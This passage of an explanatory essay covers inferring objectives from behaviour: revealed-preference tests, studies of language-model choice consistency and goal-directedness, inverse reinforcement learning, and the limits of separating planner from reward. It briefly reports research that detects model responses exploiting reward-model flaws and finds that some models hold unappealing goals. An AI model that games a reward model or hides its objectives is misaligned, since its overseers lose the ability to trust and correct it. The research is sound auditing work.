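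Choi and colleagues list several ways in which people with real preferences could fail the test. They may slip with the mouse, simplify a hard problem with a rule of thumb, or judge each outcome against a reference point that moves during the experiment. A person can also pass by following a senseless rule, such as putting every point in the blue account. This scores a perfect 1 because the choices fit a utility function in which only blue points count. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so in many rounds that person is buying the more expensive points with no better chance of being paid.

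To catch such cases, the researchers added a mirror image of each person's choices, with blue and red exchanged, and tested the doubled record. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The second test is harder because it assumes that people could reasonably care about money but not about the colour of an account.

### Whether any behaviour would pass

Critics of revealed preference object that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so no record could show that an actor lacks an objective. This is true if utility functions are unrestricted. Chambers and colleagues note that complete indifference fits everything an actor could do. Afriat's theorem can rule out some behaviour because it assumes that the actor wants more of what it buys, and that a guard at the shrine in one month is the same good as a guard there in the next. The officials could always reconcile record A with a stable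 objective by dropping the second assumption. If shrine guards in snow and shrine guards in flood are different goods, the militia never faced the same options twice and can't have contradicted itself.

The economist Amartya Sen gave an example in which some redescription of the options seems right. A dinner guest would like an apple but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the basket. If there had been two, he would have taken one. This breaks a condition that *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) states. If an actor chooses something from a larger menu, it must also choose it from any smaller menu that still includes it. The guest would take a particular apple if another were beside it, but he leaves the same apple when it is the only one. When an actor picks one option from every menu, its choices fit a ranking of the options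 if and only if they satisfy this condition.

The guest nevertheless has a stable aim, which is to eat an apple without being rude. If the observer describes the options as "take the last apple", "take one of several" and "take nothing", the contradiction disappears. But an observer could redescribe the options after every failure. To keep the test meaningful, he has to decide which features may matter before he looks at the choices, or else test the new description on fresh ones. If the guest cares about leaving the last apple for others, the observer can expect him to take it once the host brings in a second basket. If the officials suspect that the militia values the shrine more in the pilgrimage season, they can compare its choices in one June with those in another, and may still find them inconsistent.

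Explanations that involve several objectives need the same care. Krishnamurthy describes a test for whether the members of a group, each with a stable utility function, are dividing a common budget according to their bargaining power, which may change from month to month. Record A passes this test. Suppose the priests care only about guards at the shrine and the toll collectors care only about guards at the bridge. Then the priests controlled 8 of the 10 wagonloads in the first month and 2 in the second. But with two sites and two such factions, every possible record would pass, because each faction uses its whole share on its own site. Unless the officials have evidence of who controlled the supplies, the two-faction explanation fits record A no better than it would have fit any other record.

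An actor can fail the test and still choose systematically. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first rules out any hotel if another has more stars and costs less, then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose hotel B beats hotel C on both counts. From A, B and C, the traveller rules out C and picks A. If B is removed, C is no longer ruled out, and he may pick it over A. That violates the menu condition, but the two-step procedure still yields predictions. If adding a hotel to a list makes him switch from his earlier pick to a third hotel, he should never choose that earlier pick from any list that includes the added hotel.

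An actor can also pass while wanting something different from what its choices suggest. Rubinstein and Salant imagine an employer who receives candidates' files in alphabetical order and always takes the top one without reading it. His choices are consistent, and an observer would conclude that his ranking of the candidates by merit happens to be alphabetical. Shuffling the files would show that he just takes whichever is on top. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), a study of household purchases, notes that shoppers who satisfy GARP choose as if they were maximising a utility function, but do not do so consciously.

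### Testing an unfamiliar machine through noise

So far the officials have known exactly how many guards the militia posted. Krishnamurthy considers an observer with poorer information, who flies drones past an adversary's radar to find out whether it is adapting to them in pursuit of some goal. In one version, the radar divides its time among several drones. The "price" of watching a drone is how precisely the radar can already predict its movements, and the radar has a limited budget of precision. The observer sets the prices by making the drones manoeuvre, and equipment on each drone estimates how much time the radar devotes to that drone. The observer can then apply Afriat's inequalities without knowing how the radar works.

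If the estimates are noisy, even a radar that maximises a utility function perfectly will seem inconsistent. Krishnamurthy therefore finds the smallest allowance that, when added to every cost difference in the inequalities, gives them a solution. For record A this is 2 wagonloads, since each unchosen deployment cost 2 too few. The observer then simulates the measurement errors many times, each time noting the largest error in any cost comparison. Suppose he accepts a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing a consistent actor. If errors of 2 wagonloads or more appear in 30 per cent of the simulations, miscounting could easily explain record A. If they appear in 1 per cent, he concludes that the militia was not maximising any utility function of the kind he is testing for.

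This procedure keeps the rate of false accusations below the chosen limit, provided the observer has described the noise correctly, but he may still fail to detect an actor with no objective. He assumes that the actor is a maximiser unless the evidence is strong enough to reject this, so if his instruments are very poor, nearly every actor will pass. Krishnamurthy therefore gives a method for improving the manoeuvres. The observer repeatedly makes small random changes to the whole set, estimates how often inconsistent behaviour would pass the test, and moves towards sets that detect more of it.

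### Language models

Researchers can easily give a language model thousands of budgets, and they began doing so soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on choices about risk, time, food and sharing money with others. Andrews reports that its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. He adds that each task involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, and that richer tasks might expose more contradictions.

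*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of these tasks on newer models, with 25 budgets in each of 100 simulated sessions. In choices about risk, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both had an average consistency score of 1.000, and two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.980 and 0.953. Averages for people in similar experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980. Only the smaller models became less consistent when they had to make all 25 decisions in one reply, or to pick from a list instead of naming an amount.

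These scores show consistency within a session, which isn't enough to establish a stable objective. When Wang and colleagues told the models to act as people of various ages or occupations, the models' efficiency scores hardly changed. But in other games, about sharing, cooperation and risk, the assigned occupation significantly changed what the models chose. A model can therefore choose as consistently in the role of an accountant in one conversation as in the role of a nurse in the next, but with different preferences. For this reason, Andrews recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within that batch. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP, so how roles affect consistency itself remains unsettled.

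*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. Twelve models chose between investments with different returns and risks. They ranked the investments consistently and almost never chose one that was worse in both respects. All twelve were averse to risk, to degrees that varied by developer. But moving an investment to another place in the list could change how much a model favoured it, and adding a plainly worse third investment could change the strength of its preference between the original two. This resembles the polite guest's dependence on the menu, except that manners don't explain it. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, and the instability affected a model's actual choices only when it valued two investments almost equally.

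Researchers disagree about how far such results extend beyond money. Andrews describes a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility and sometimes have unappealing goals. In 2026 Ajayi and colleagues tested such preferences under more demanding conditions and found substantial incoherence. Another 2026 study found that models' stated probabilities don't fully explain their decisions. Andrews proposes using violations of axioms such as GARP as a penalty in training. He warns that this would make a model's objective coherent without making it good, and a developer who trained a model this way could no longer treat its consistency as evidence that it had formed a stable objective on its own.

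### Measuring the pursuit of a particular goal

GARP tests whether any objective fits. An observer with a candidate objective can instead measure how strongly the actor pursues it, which AI researchers call its *goal-directedness*. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier measures. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed scoring an actor by how well an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming, much as Dennett would, that it has a given utility function. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed taking the actor's abilities into account, so that an agent that tries hard and fails doesn't count as indifferent to the goal. They found that a language model's goal-directedness was measurably different from its performance.

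Arghal and colleagues tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, could find its way to a goal square in grids with walls. It made more wrong moves on larger and more crowded grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

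The researchers then left the key in the grid but removed the door. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key. An observer who had seen only the grids with doors could not have told that the model was drawn to keys for any reason other than opening doors. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress, perhaps from descriptions of games.

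They also tried to separate the model's mistakes about the grid from failures to pursue the goal. They trained a small network to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity, including the positions of the model itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate representation. Some of these moves would be right by chance, however, because there are only four possible moves and more than one is often correct. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction can't exactly match the model's representation. When the researchers altered this activity in a single layer of the model, its moves did not change,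 so it is unclear whether the model was using the information they had decoded.

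## Finding every objective that fits the observed behaviour

Arghal and colleagues knew which square was the goal before they measured how well a model pursued it. The officials in the capital don't know the militia's goal, so they have to infer which objectives could have produced its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this for objectives written as reward functions. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and much of the theory is about how they differ and when the differences matter.

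*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a controller's costs by watching its optimal policy. The paper also explains that any reward that fits the behaviour is enough to imitate an actor in its present environment, but predicting what the actor will do in a changed environment may require its actual reward.

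### From a record to a set of rewards

Suppose a militia patrol uses a path with three stops, in this order: the camp, the bridge and the shrine. Each day it chooses forward or back and moves one stop in that direction. If it chooses forward at the shrine or back at the camp, it stays where it is.

The officials first count how often the patrol makes each move at each stop, which gives them an estimate of its policy. They also count where each move leads, which gives them an estimate of the environment. Both estimates become exact in the long run if the patrol keeps returning to every stop and trying every move. Next, the officials assume how the patrol turns rewards into choices, for instance that it always makes the best move. Finally, they work out which reward functions would lead such a patrol to follow the estimated policy. If they are wrong about how the patrol chooses, the reward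 functions they find may be wrong too.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell solved the last step for an actor that always chooses optimally, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that rewards depend only on the actor's situation, and they labelled the actions so that the actor always takes action a1. Its policy is then optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^-1 R ≥ 0.

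R is a list of rewards, one for each situation. P_a1 is a table of probabilities, with a row for each situation the actor might be in and a column for each situation it might reach by taking a1. P_a is the corresponding table for the other action. γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. The exponent −1 means the inverse of a matrix. The inequality has to hold in every situation.

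The product (I − γP_a1)^-1 R gives the total discounted reward the actor can expect from each situation if it keeps following its policy. It equals R + γP_a1 R + γ²P_a1² R and so on, which is today's reward plus the discounted rewards expected on all later days. Multiplying these totals by P_a1 gives the average value of the situations the observed action leads to, and multiplying them by P_a gives the same average for an alternative action. The condition requires that, in every situation, the average for the observed action is at least as high as the average for any alternative. Today's reward drops out of the comparison because the actor receives it whichever action it takes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Oh, derives the condition from Bellman's optimality principle.

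Suppose the patrol always moves forward and then stays at the shrine. Let γ be 0.9, and let a day be worth 0 in camp, b at the bridge and s at the shrine. The totals are 10s from the shrine, b + 9s from the bridge and 0.9b + 8.1s from the camp. The condition then becomes three inequalities:

- at the camp, 0.1b + 0.9s ≥ 0
- at the bridge, 1.9s ≥ 0.9b
- at the shrine, s ≥ b

If s is 1, b could be 0, 0.9 or −1. The militia might care only about the shrine, value the bridge almost as much, or dislike the bridge but tolerate it on the way to the shrine. The officials can rule out that the militia values a day at the bridge more than a day at the shrine, because then its patrol would not stay at the shrine.

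The condition can't rule out a reward of zero everywhere, because every total would then be zero and the condition would require only that 0 ≥ 0. A zero reward fits any policy, including one of fleeing the valley, just as complete indifference fits any record of purchases. It therefore doesn't explain the observed behaviour.

### When the actor's choices are noisy

Few actors take the same action every time. In a common model of noisy choice, the actor maximises its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is λ times the *entropy* of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them over the available actions. The actor takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. It nearly always takes the best action when λ is close to zero and chooses almost at random when λ is very large.

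An observer can learn more from noisy choices than from perfectly consistent ones. If a guest takes tea every morning, the observer learns only that she prefers it to coffee. If she takes tea on four mornings in five, and this model describes her, tea is worth λ log 4 (about 1.39λ) more to her than coffee.

But Cao and colleagues proved that even perfect knowledge of a noisy policy leaves a large set of possible rewards. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each situation. The following reward then produces exactly the observed policy:

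R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the actor takes action a in situation s, s′ is the next situation, and E is the average over the situations that might come next. The function v is the total, including the bonus, that an actor with this reward would expect from each situation. The policy gives no direct information about v.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and the patrol leaves camp for the bridge on 80 per cent of days and stays in camp on the rest. If v is 0 everywhere, the reward is log 0.8 = −0.22 for leaving and log 0.2 = −1.61 for staying, so the patrol seems to like the march. Now let v be 5 at the camp and 10 at the bridge. The reward becomes −0.22 + 5 − 9 = −4.22 for leaving and −1.61 + 5 − 4.5 = −1.11 for staying. With these values, the patrol seems to dislike the march but goes for what it expects to gain at the bridge. Both accounts fit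 the record perfectly, because behaviour reflects the sum of an immediate reward and the value of what comes later, and the observer can't tell how much each contributes.

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n situations and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so a policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n numbers free. The path has six rewards and three observed probabilities, so three numbers remain free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to environments with a continuous range of situations and actions. It adds that the observer can't determine rewards for cases that never arise under the actor's policy.

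A deadline can remove most of this freedom. Suppose the patrol makes many trips of a fixed length, its reward function stays the same, and the officials know how much it values each place where a trip might end. On the last day, its choice depends only on that day's reward and on where the trip ends. On earlier days, its choice also depends on what is still to come, so the officials can separate immediate rewards from the value of what follows by watching how its choices change as the deadline approaches. By a theorem of Cao and colleagues, trips of three moves from the camp would be enough to determine every reward on this path, except for a constant added to all of them. The officials would still have to know λ and the discount factor.

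### Different tables for the same aim

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because some changes to a reward function never affect which policies are best. Ng and colleagues described one such change, called *potential shaping*, in 1999. The observer gives each situation a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a sequence of moves, the additions cancel out because the actor gains the discounted potential of each situation on arrival and loses the same amount on leaving. Only the potential of the starting situation remains, and it changes the total equally for every policy. The term v(s) − γE[v(s′)] in the previous formula is the expected value of this addition when Φ equals −v.

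Suppose the patrol gets a reward of 1 for reaching the shrine, where its journey ends, and nothing for any other move. The second column of figures in the table shows the rewards after the bridge is given a potential of 1 and the other stops a potential of 0. For example, the reward for moving from the camp to the bridge becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Shaped reward, shortcut set to 0 |
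|---|---|---|---|
| Camp to bridge | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bridge to shrine | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting at the bridge | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Bridge back to camp | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Waiting in camp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Camp straight to shrine (no path at present) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shaped rewards describe the same militia as the original ones, although an official who read them literally would conclude that the militia wants to reach the bridge and doesn't care about going on to the shrine. A patrol that marches straight from the camp to the shrine earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original rewards and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9 under the shaped ones. If it waits a day at the bridge, it earns 0.81 either way. If it waits there for ever, it earns 0 either way, because under the shaped rewards the penalties for waiting eventually cancel the reward for reaching the bridge. As long as the discount factor stays the same,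 policies rank in the same order under both sets of rewards in every environment. An observer should therefore compare reward functions by the behaviour each would produce, not by which entries are largest.

### Rewards that agree only for now

The last column of the table shows a harmful kind of ambiguity. Suppose an official has the shaped rewards without the bottom row. He sees that going from the bridge to the shrine is worth 0, and assumes that going there straight from the camp would also be worth 0. No patrol can show that he is wrong, because there is no direct path. If engineers then build one, a militia with the original or shaped rewards would take it, since a reward of 1 now is better than a total of 0.9 through the bridge. A militia with the rewards the official assumed would keep using the bridge.

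It wouldn't help him to insist that reaching the shrine must be worth the same from either direction. The original rewards and his own both meet this requirement, but the harmless shaped rewards do not.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such changes *S′-redistribution*. They change the rewards for particular outcomes but keep each action's average reward the same under the current *dynamics*, which is how actions lead from one situation to the next. An outcome that never happens can have any reward, as in the last row of the table. When an action has several possible outcomes, the observer can also raise the reward for one and lower it for another to keep the average the same.

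Suppose a militia can attempt one march to the shrine each winter, and half the time government troops stop it and a fight follows. One militia values arriving at 1 and fighting at 0, and another values arriving at 0 and fighting at 1. Marching is worth 0.5 to both on average, so if staying in camp is worth 0.3, both will march, and the officials can't tell which militia wants to reach the shrine and which wants to fight. If the government withdraws most of its troops and the chance of arriving rises to 90 per cent, marching will be worth 0.9 to the first militia and 0.1 to the second, so the second will stay in camp.

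Skalse and Abate worked out exactly what an observer can't determine under each of the three standard models of choice. An *optimal* actor always takes a best action. A *Boltzmann-rational* actor chooses noisily, with probabilities that depend on how good each action would be if the actor behaved optimally afterwards. A *maximum causal entropy* actor receives the bonus for unpredictability described above, and takes account of its own later randomness when it plans. A traveller who plans this way might choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections he could miss.

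| Assumed way of choosing | Changes to the reward that the behaviour can't reveal | What the behaviour fixes in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every situation | Which policies are best, but rarely how the others rank |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | How all policies rank |
| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | How all policies rank |

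The first row assumes that the observer knows all the best actions in each situation. If two moves are equally good and the patrol always makes the same one, the officials can't see the tie in the record, and they may not be able to recover even the full set of best policies. If the militia really chooses in one of the noisy ways described in the other two rows, and nothing about the valley changes, the officials can work out how it ranks every policy open to it.

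They lose this guarantee when the valley changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for those that rank all policies alike, to 1, the greatest possible distance. They prove that if the dynamics change even in a single situation, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include pairs as far apart as 1 in the new environment. A change in the discount factor has the same effect, unless the actor's choices never influence what happens next. These worst-case results show that some fitting rewards would be badly wrong in the new valley, but not that the officials are likely to choose one. To choose better, the officials need some reason beyond the patrols to prefer one reward over another, or observations from more than one environment.

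### Picking one reward from many

Observers often want a single reward function, so they add a rule for choosing among those that fit. Ng and Russell used a *maximum margin* rule, which selects rewards that make the observed policy clearly better than the alternatives. For each situation, they took the difference in value between the observed action and the next best one, then looked for the reward function that maximised the sum of these differences. They limited the size of the rewards, because otherwise doubling them would always increase the sum, and subtracted a penalty for large rewards to favour simple answers.

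Suppose the patrol marches along the path to the shrine and stays there, and each daily reward must lie between −1 and 1. With no penalty, the rule assigns 1 to the shrine and −1 to both the camp and the bridge, so the militia seems to hate everywhere but the shrine. With a penalty of 2.5 per unit of reward, it assigns 1 to the shrine and 0 to the other two. With a penalty of 4, it assigns 0 everywhere. The patrol's behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the penalty, which the officials chose. Maximum margin assumes that the actor has strong and simple preferences, and the record can't confirm this.

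*Maximum entropy* methods, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008, use a model of noisy choice instead. When moves have certain outcomes, the probability of a route grows exponentially with its total reward, so a route worth 1 more is about 2.7 times as likely. The model allows for occasional poor choices, which would break Ng and Russell's condition, but it still leaves v free to be chosen. Cao and colleagues argue that many such methods fix v by tacitly assuming that the actor is short-sighted, which is equivalent to giving v the same value in every situation. For the patrol that leaves camp on 80 per cent of days, this assumption would imply that it likes the march.

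A *Bayesian* method gives every reward function a prior probability and updates it on the observed behaviour, as the official did with his probabilities for the shrine and the tolls. The result is a distribution over reward functions, which shows how uncertain the observer still is. But if two reward functions predict the same behaviour, the data can't change their relative probability. If the official starts out thinking the original rewards in the table are nine times as likely as the shaped ones, he will still think so after a thousand patrols. This does no harm, because the two rank all policies alike. He will also keep his prior odds between the original rewards and the ones with a worthless shortcut, which matters more because those two don't rank all policies alike.

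Some observers don't need to pick the right objective from those that fit. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) presented an algorithm that learns a task from an expert. They note that it may never recover the expert's reward function, but that its policy performs nearly as well as the expert when judged by that function. This is enough for an engineer who wants a machine to drive like a skilled driver, but not for the officials.

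### Inferring what a language model has learned to pursue

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Nobody writes down the objective that the language model acquires. Several research groups have tried to recover it by comparing what a model writes before and after this training.

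Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used a Bayesian method in *The Alignment Auditor*. They first trained small language models to write less toxic text, with an automatic toxicity classifier in place of human judges, so they knew the reward that had shaped the models' behaviour. For many prompts, they then paired a continuation by the trained model with one by the original model. They represented each text as a list of numerical features taken from the language model, and assumed that a text's reward was a weighted sum of these features. The probability that the trained model's text is the preferred one is 50 per cent when the two rewards are equal, and rises as its reward increases relative to the other's. They started with a prior centred on zero for every weight and updated on the pairs in five rounds, using the result of each round as the prior for the next.

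The inferred reward was higher for the trained model's text in 75 per cent of pairs with Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, and in 77 per cent with the larger Llama-3.1-8B. It was better at separating toxic texts from harmless ones. In pairs containing one of each, the harmless text scored higher 83 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 92 per cent with the larger. The method worked less well for helpfulness, which is harder to define, and the corresponding figure was 70 per cent for both models.

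Bou and colleagues also retrained the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", which scored well but made no sense. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as when trained on the true classifier. A reward function can therefore rank existing texts fairly well and still be a poor guide to what a model trained on it will do, because training leads the model to write texts unlike those the observer had seen.

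The distribution of possible rewards helped to show where the inferred objective was unreliable. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether they could recognise the resulting texts. The toxicity score did little better than chance, but the inferred reward was more uncertain for an affected text than for a normal one 86 to 88 per cent of the time. This uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.989 with how far a text's features lay from those of the training texts. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because, when a reward is a weighted sum of features with uncertain weights, more extreme features almost automatically make the reward more uncertain.

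Bou and colleagues present the fact that the distribution narrowed over five rounds as evidence that they had reduced the ambiguity. Five rounds of inference gave a far narrower distribution than a single round, but almost the same accuracy on pairs, 75 per cent against 76. In exact Bayesian updating, five batches of data lead to the same distribution as one large batch, so the narrower result must come from additional data or the method's approximations, not from working in rounds. A narrow distribution can also be centred on the wrong reward if the true one is not a weighted sum of the chosen features. The researchers acknowledge that assuming a weighted sum is restrictive, that the features may be poor, and that they tested only small and medium-sized models against a classifier rather than human judgement.

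They also avoided much of the ambiguity described earlier by treating each response as a single choice with no later consequences, so the observer doesn't have to separate immediate reward from future value. This is reasonable for a continuation of about 20 *tokens*, the words and word fragments in which a model writes. It would be less reasonable for an agent that works for hours and may write something now to gain an advantage later.

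Another way to narrow the set of rewards is to concentrate on the hardest comparisons. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight to pairs of texts that the inferred reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally, and requires a larger gap between the two texts. The paper proves that these requirements shrink the set of fitting rewards, and reports that retraining with the resulting rewards reduced toxicity nearly as much as retraining with the true reward. The proof doesn't show that the true reward remains in the smaller set. If the true reward scores two texts almost equally, requiring a large gap between them could exclude it.

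In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. They taught the network to pick out one response from the trained model among several from the original model. In their theory, the reward for a response is the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made it, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A response that has become four times as likely therefore has a reward 1.39 higher than one whose probability hasn't changed. The constant plays the same part as v in Cao and colleagues' formula, and doesn't affect which response to a prompt is better.

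The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. When the researchers trained new models on them, judges preferred the new models' responses to those of the original trained models about half the time. The researchers also broke the reward down into interpretable features and used these to detect, with over 90 per cent precision, responses that exploited flaws in the reward model. Beigi and colleagues accept that several reward functions could produce the same policy, and say they need only one that explains how training changed the model's behaviour, not the exact one used in training. Such a reward would omit anything the model was already inclined to do before that training.

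## Allowing for mistakes and biases in the actor's choices

All these methods assume something about the actor's *planner*, its way of turning an objective into behaviour. The usual assumption is *noisy rationality*. In its Boltzmann form, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the actor picks the better option.

Suppose the militia can keep its reserves at the shrine or send them to the bridge, and it keeps them at the shrine 80 per cent of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so β times the difference in value must be log 4, or 1.39. We can infer only this product from the record. If β is 1, the shrine is worth 1.39 more to the militia than the bridge, and if β is 2, it is worth 0.69 more. If β is −1, the bridge is worth 1.39 more, but the militia tends to choose the option it values less.

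Whether β is 1 or 2 matters little, because values have no natural unit. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who assumes the wrong positive β can still work out how the actor ranks all its policies. Assuming the wrong sign reverses the ranking. Nothing in the record rules out a militia that reliably acts against its own wishes, though most people would dismiss the idea.

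### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) developed this problem into a general argument. The paper treats a planner as a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The observer knows the actor's complete policy and has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

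Every reward function is consistent with an actor's observed behaviour when paired with some planner, meaning a process that turns a reward function into a policy. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. A militia with this planner would guard a shrine in the same way whether it wanted the shrine to survive or the price of salt to fall.

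Whatever an outsider does to help the militia, there is therefore some reward function he can't rule out under which his policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Researchers often avoid such results by preferring simple explanations (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here, because some absurd explanations are very simple. The table applies their examples to a militia that always guards the shrine.

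| Explanation | What the militia wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To keep the shrine safe | Plans fairly well, with some human errors |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed policy whatever it wants |
| Greedy | To do exactly what it does at each moment | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | To do anything except what it does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
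| Reversed | To see the shrine destroyed | Plans as in the ordinary explanation, but for the opposite of what it wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. The greedy one gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other, so the militia is perfectly rational by definition. The anti-greedy one gives −1 to the action taken, so every choice is a mistake. The reversed explanation puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function, and the two signs cancel.

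### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for the militia's policy is 10,000 bits long. A computer can get the policy from any of the explanations by running the planner on the reward function. If the instruction to do this takes 100 bits, no explanation can be shorter than 9,900 bits, because the explanation and the instruction would then form a shorter program for the policy. The greedy explanation needs only the policy and a short rule for turning it into rewards. If the rule also takes 100 bits, that explanation is 10,100 bits long, within 200 bits of the minimum.

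The ordinary explanation must also specify which of the militia's actions are mistakes and how large each one is. If this brings its length to 12,000 bits, an observer who prefers short programs will choose the greedy explanation. The reversed explanation is about as long as the ordinary one, because two minus signs add little length.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that parts of this argument are only semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the ordinary explanation is the single symbol "0" and every other explanation is extremely long. They therefore restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or attaching a zero reward add at most a constant number of bits. They don't derive this constant, but leave readers to judge what is low enough.

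The constant matters more than the phrase "comparable complexity" suggests. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the minus signs add 10 bits, the ordinary explanation starts out about a thousand times as likely as the reversed one. A simplicity prior may therefore separate the two, but it would favour the reversed explanation in a language where that one was shorter. If the ordinary explanation is hundreds of bits longer than the degenerate ones, the prior favours the degenerate ones.

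Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the ordinary explanation is longer, and they give three arguments. First, human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to account for such differences. Second, people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in another study changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. An explanation therefore contains information about whoever devised it, as well as about the actor. Third, nobody has found a simple method despite a very long search, which they regard as evidence but not proof.

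Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If a program's running time counts as well as its length, the indifferent explanation is still among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but an observer could get round this by using the indifferent explanation in half of all situations and the greedy one in the other half.

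### Why more data doesn't help

When an actor is perfectly rational, watching it in more environments can rule out reward functions that fit its behaviour in only one. More environments don't rule out the reversed explanation. Suppose the militia moves to another valley with another shrine. A militia that wants to protect shrines and plans fairly well will guard the new one, and so will a militia that wants shrines destroyed but always plans for the opposite of what it wants. The two would also give the same answer to any offer from the capital, so officials who only want to predict that answer don't have to choose between the two explanations.

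The officials do have to decide whether the militia wants to protect the shrine or destroy it if they want to give the militia what it wants, or to predict what it would do with a better planner. Suppose the militia hires a strategist who corrects all its mistakes. It would then guard the shrine better or burn it down, depending on which it wanted. The officials could learn its objective from this only if they already knew that the strategist was improving its planning, which is an assumption about the planner.

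The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion from what he called the *easy goal inference problem*. In this problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

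Christiano argues that an AI system that imitates people needs only an accurate model of their behaviour, but a system meant to do better than they do also needs a model of which parts of that behaviour are mistakes. In his words, the error model "isn't an afterthought – it's the main affair". Predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't provide this model, because a perfect prediction includes all the person's mistakes. Christiano also doubts that the question of what someone really wants always has an answer. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean when they ask about a person's wishes. He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doesn't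 expect this to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Modelling particular biases

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies only to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner. Several researchers have therefore added assumptions, beginning with biases that psychologists already know about. Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, but people often repeat the same mistakes.

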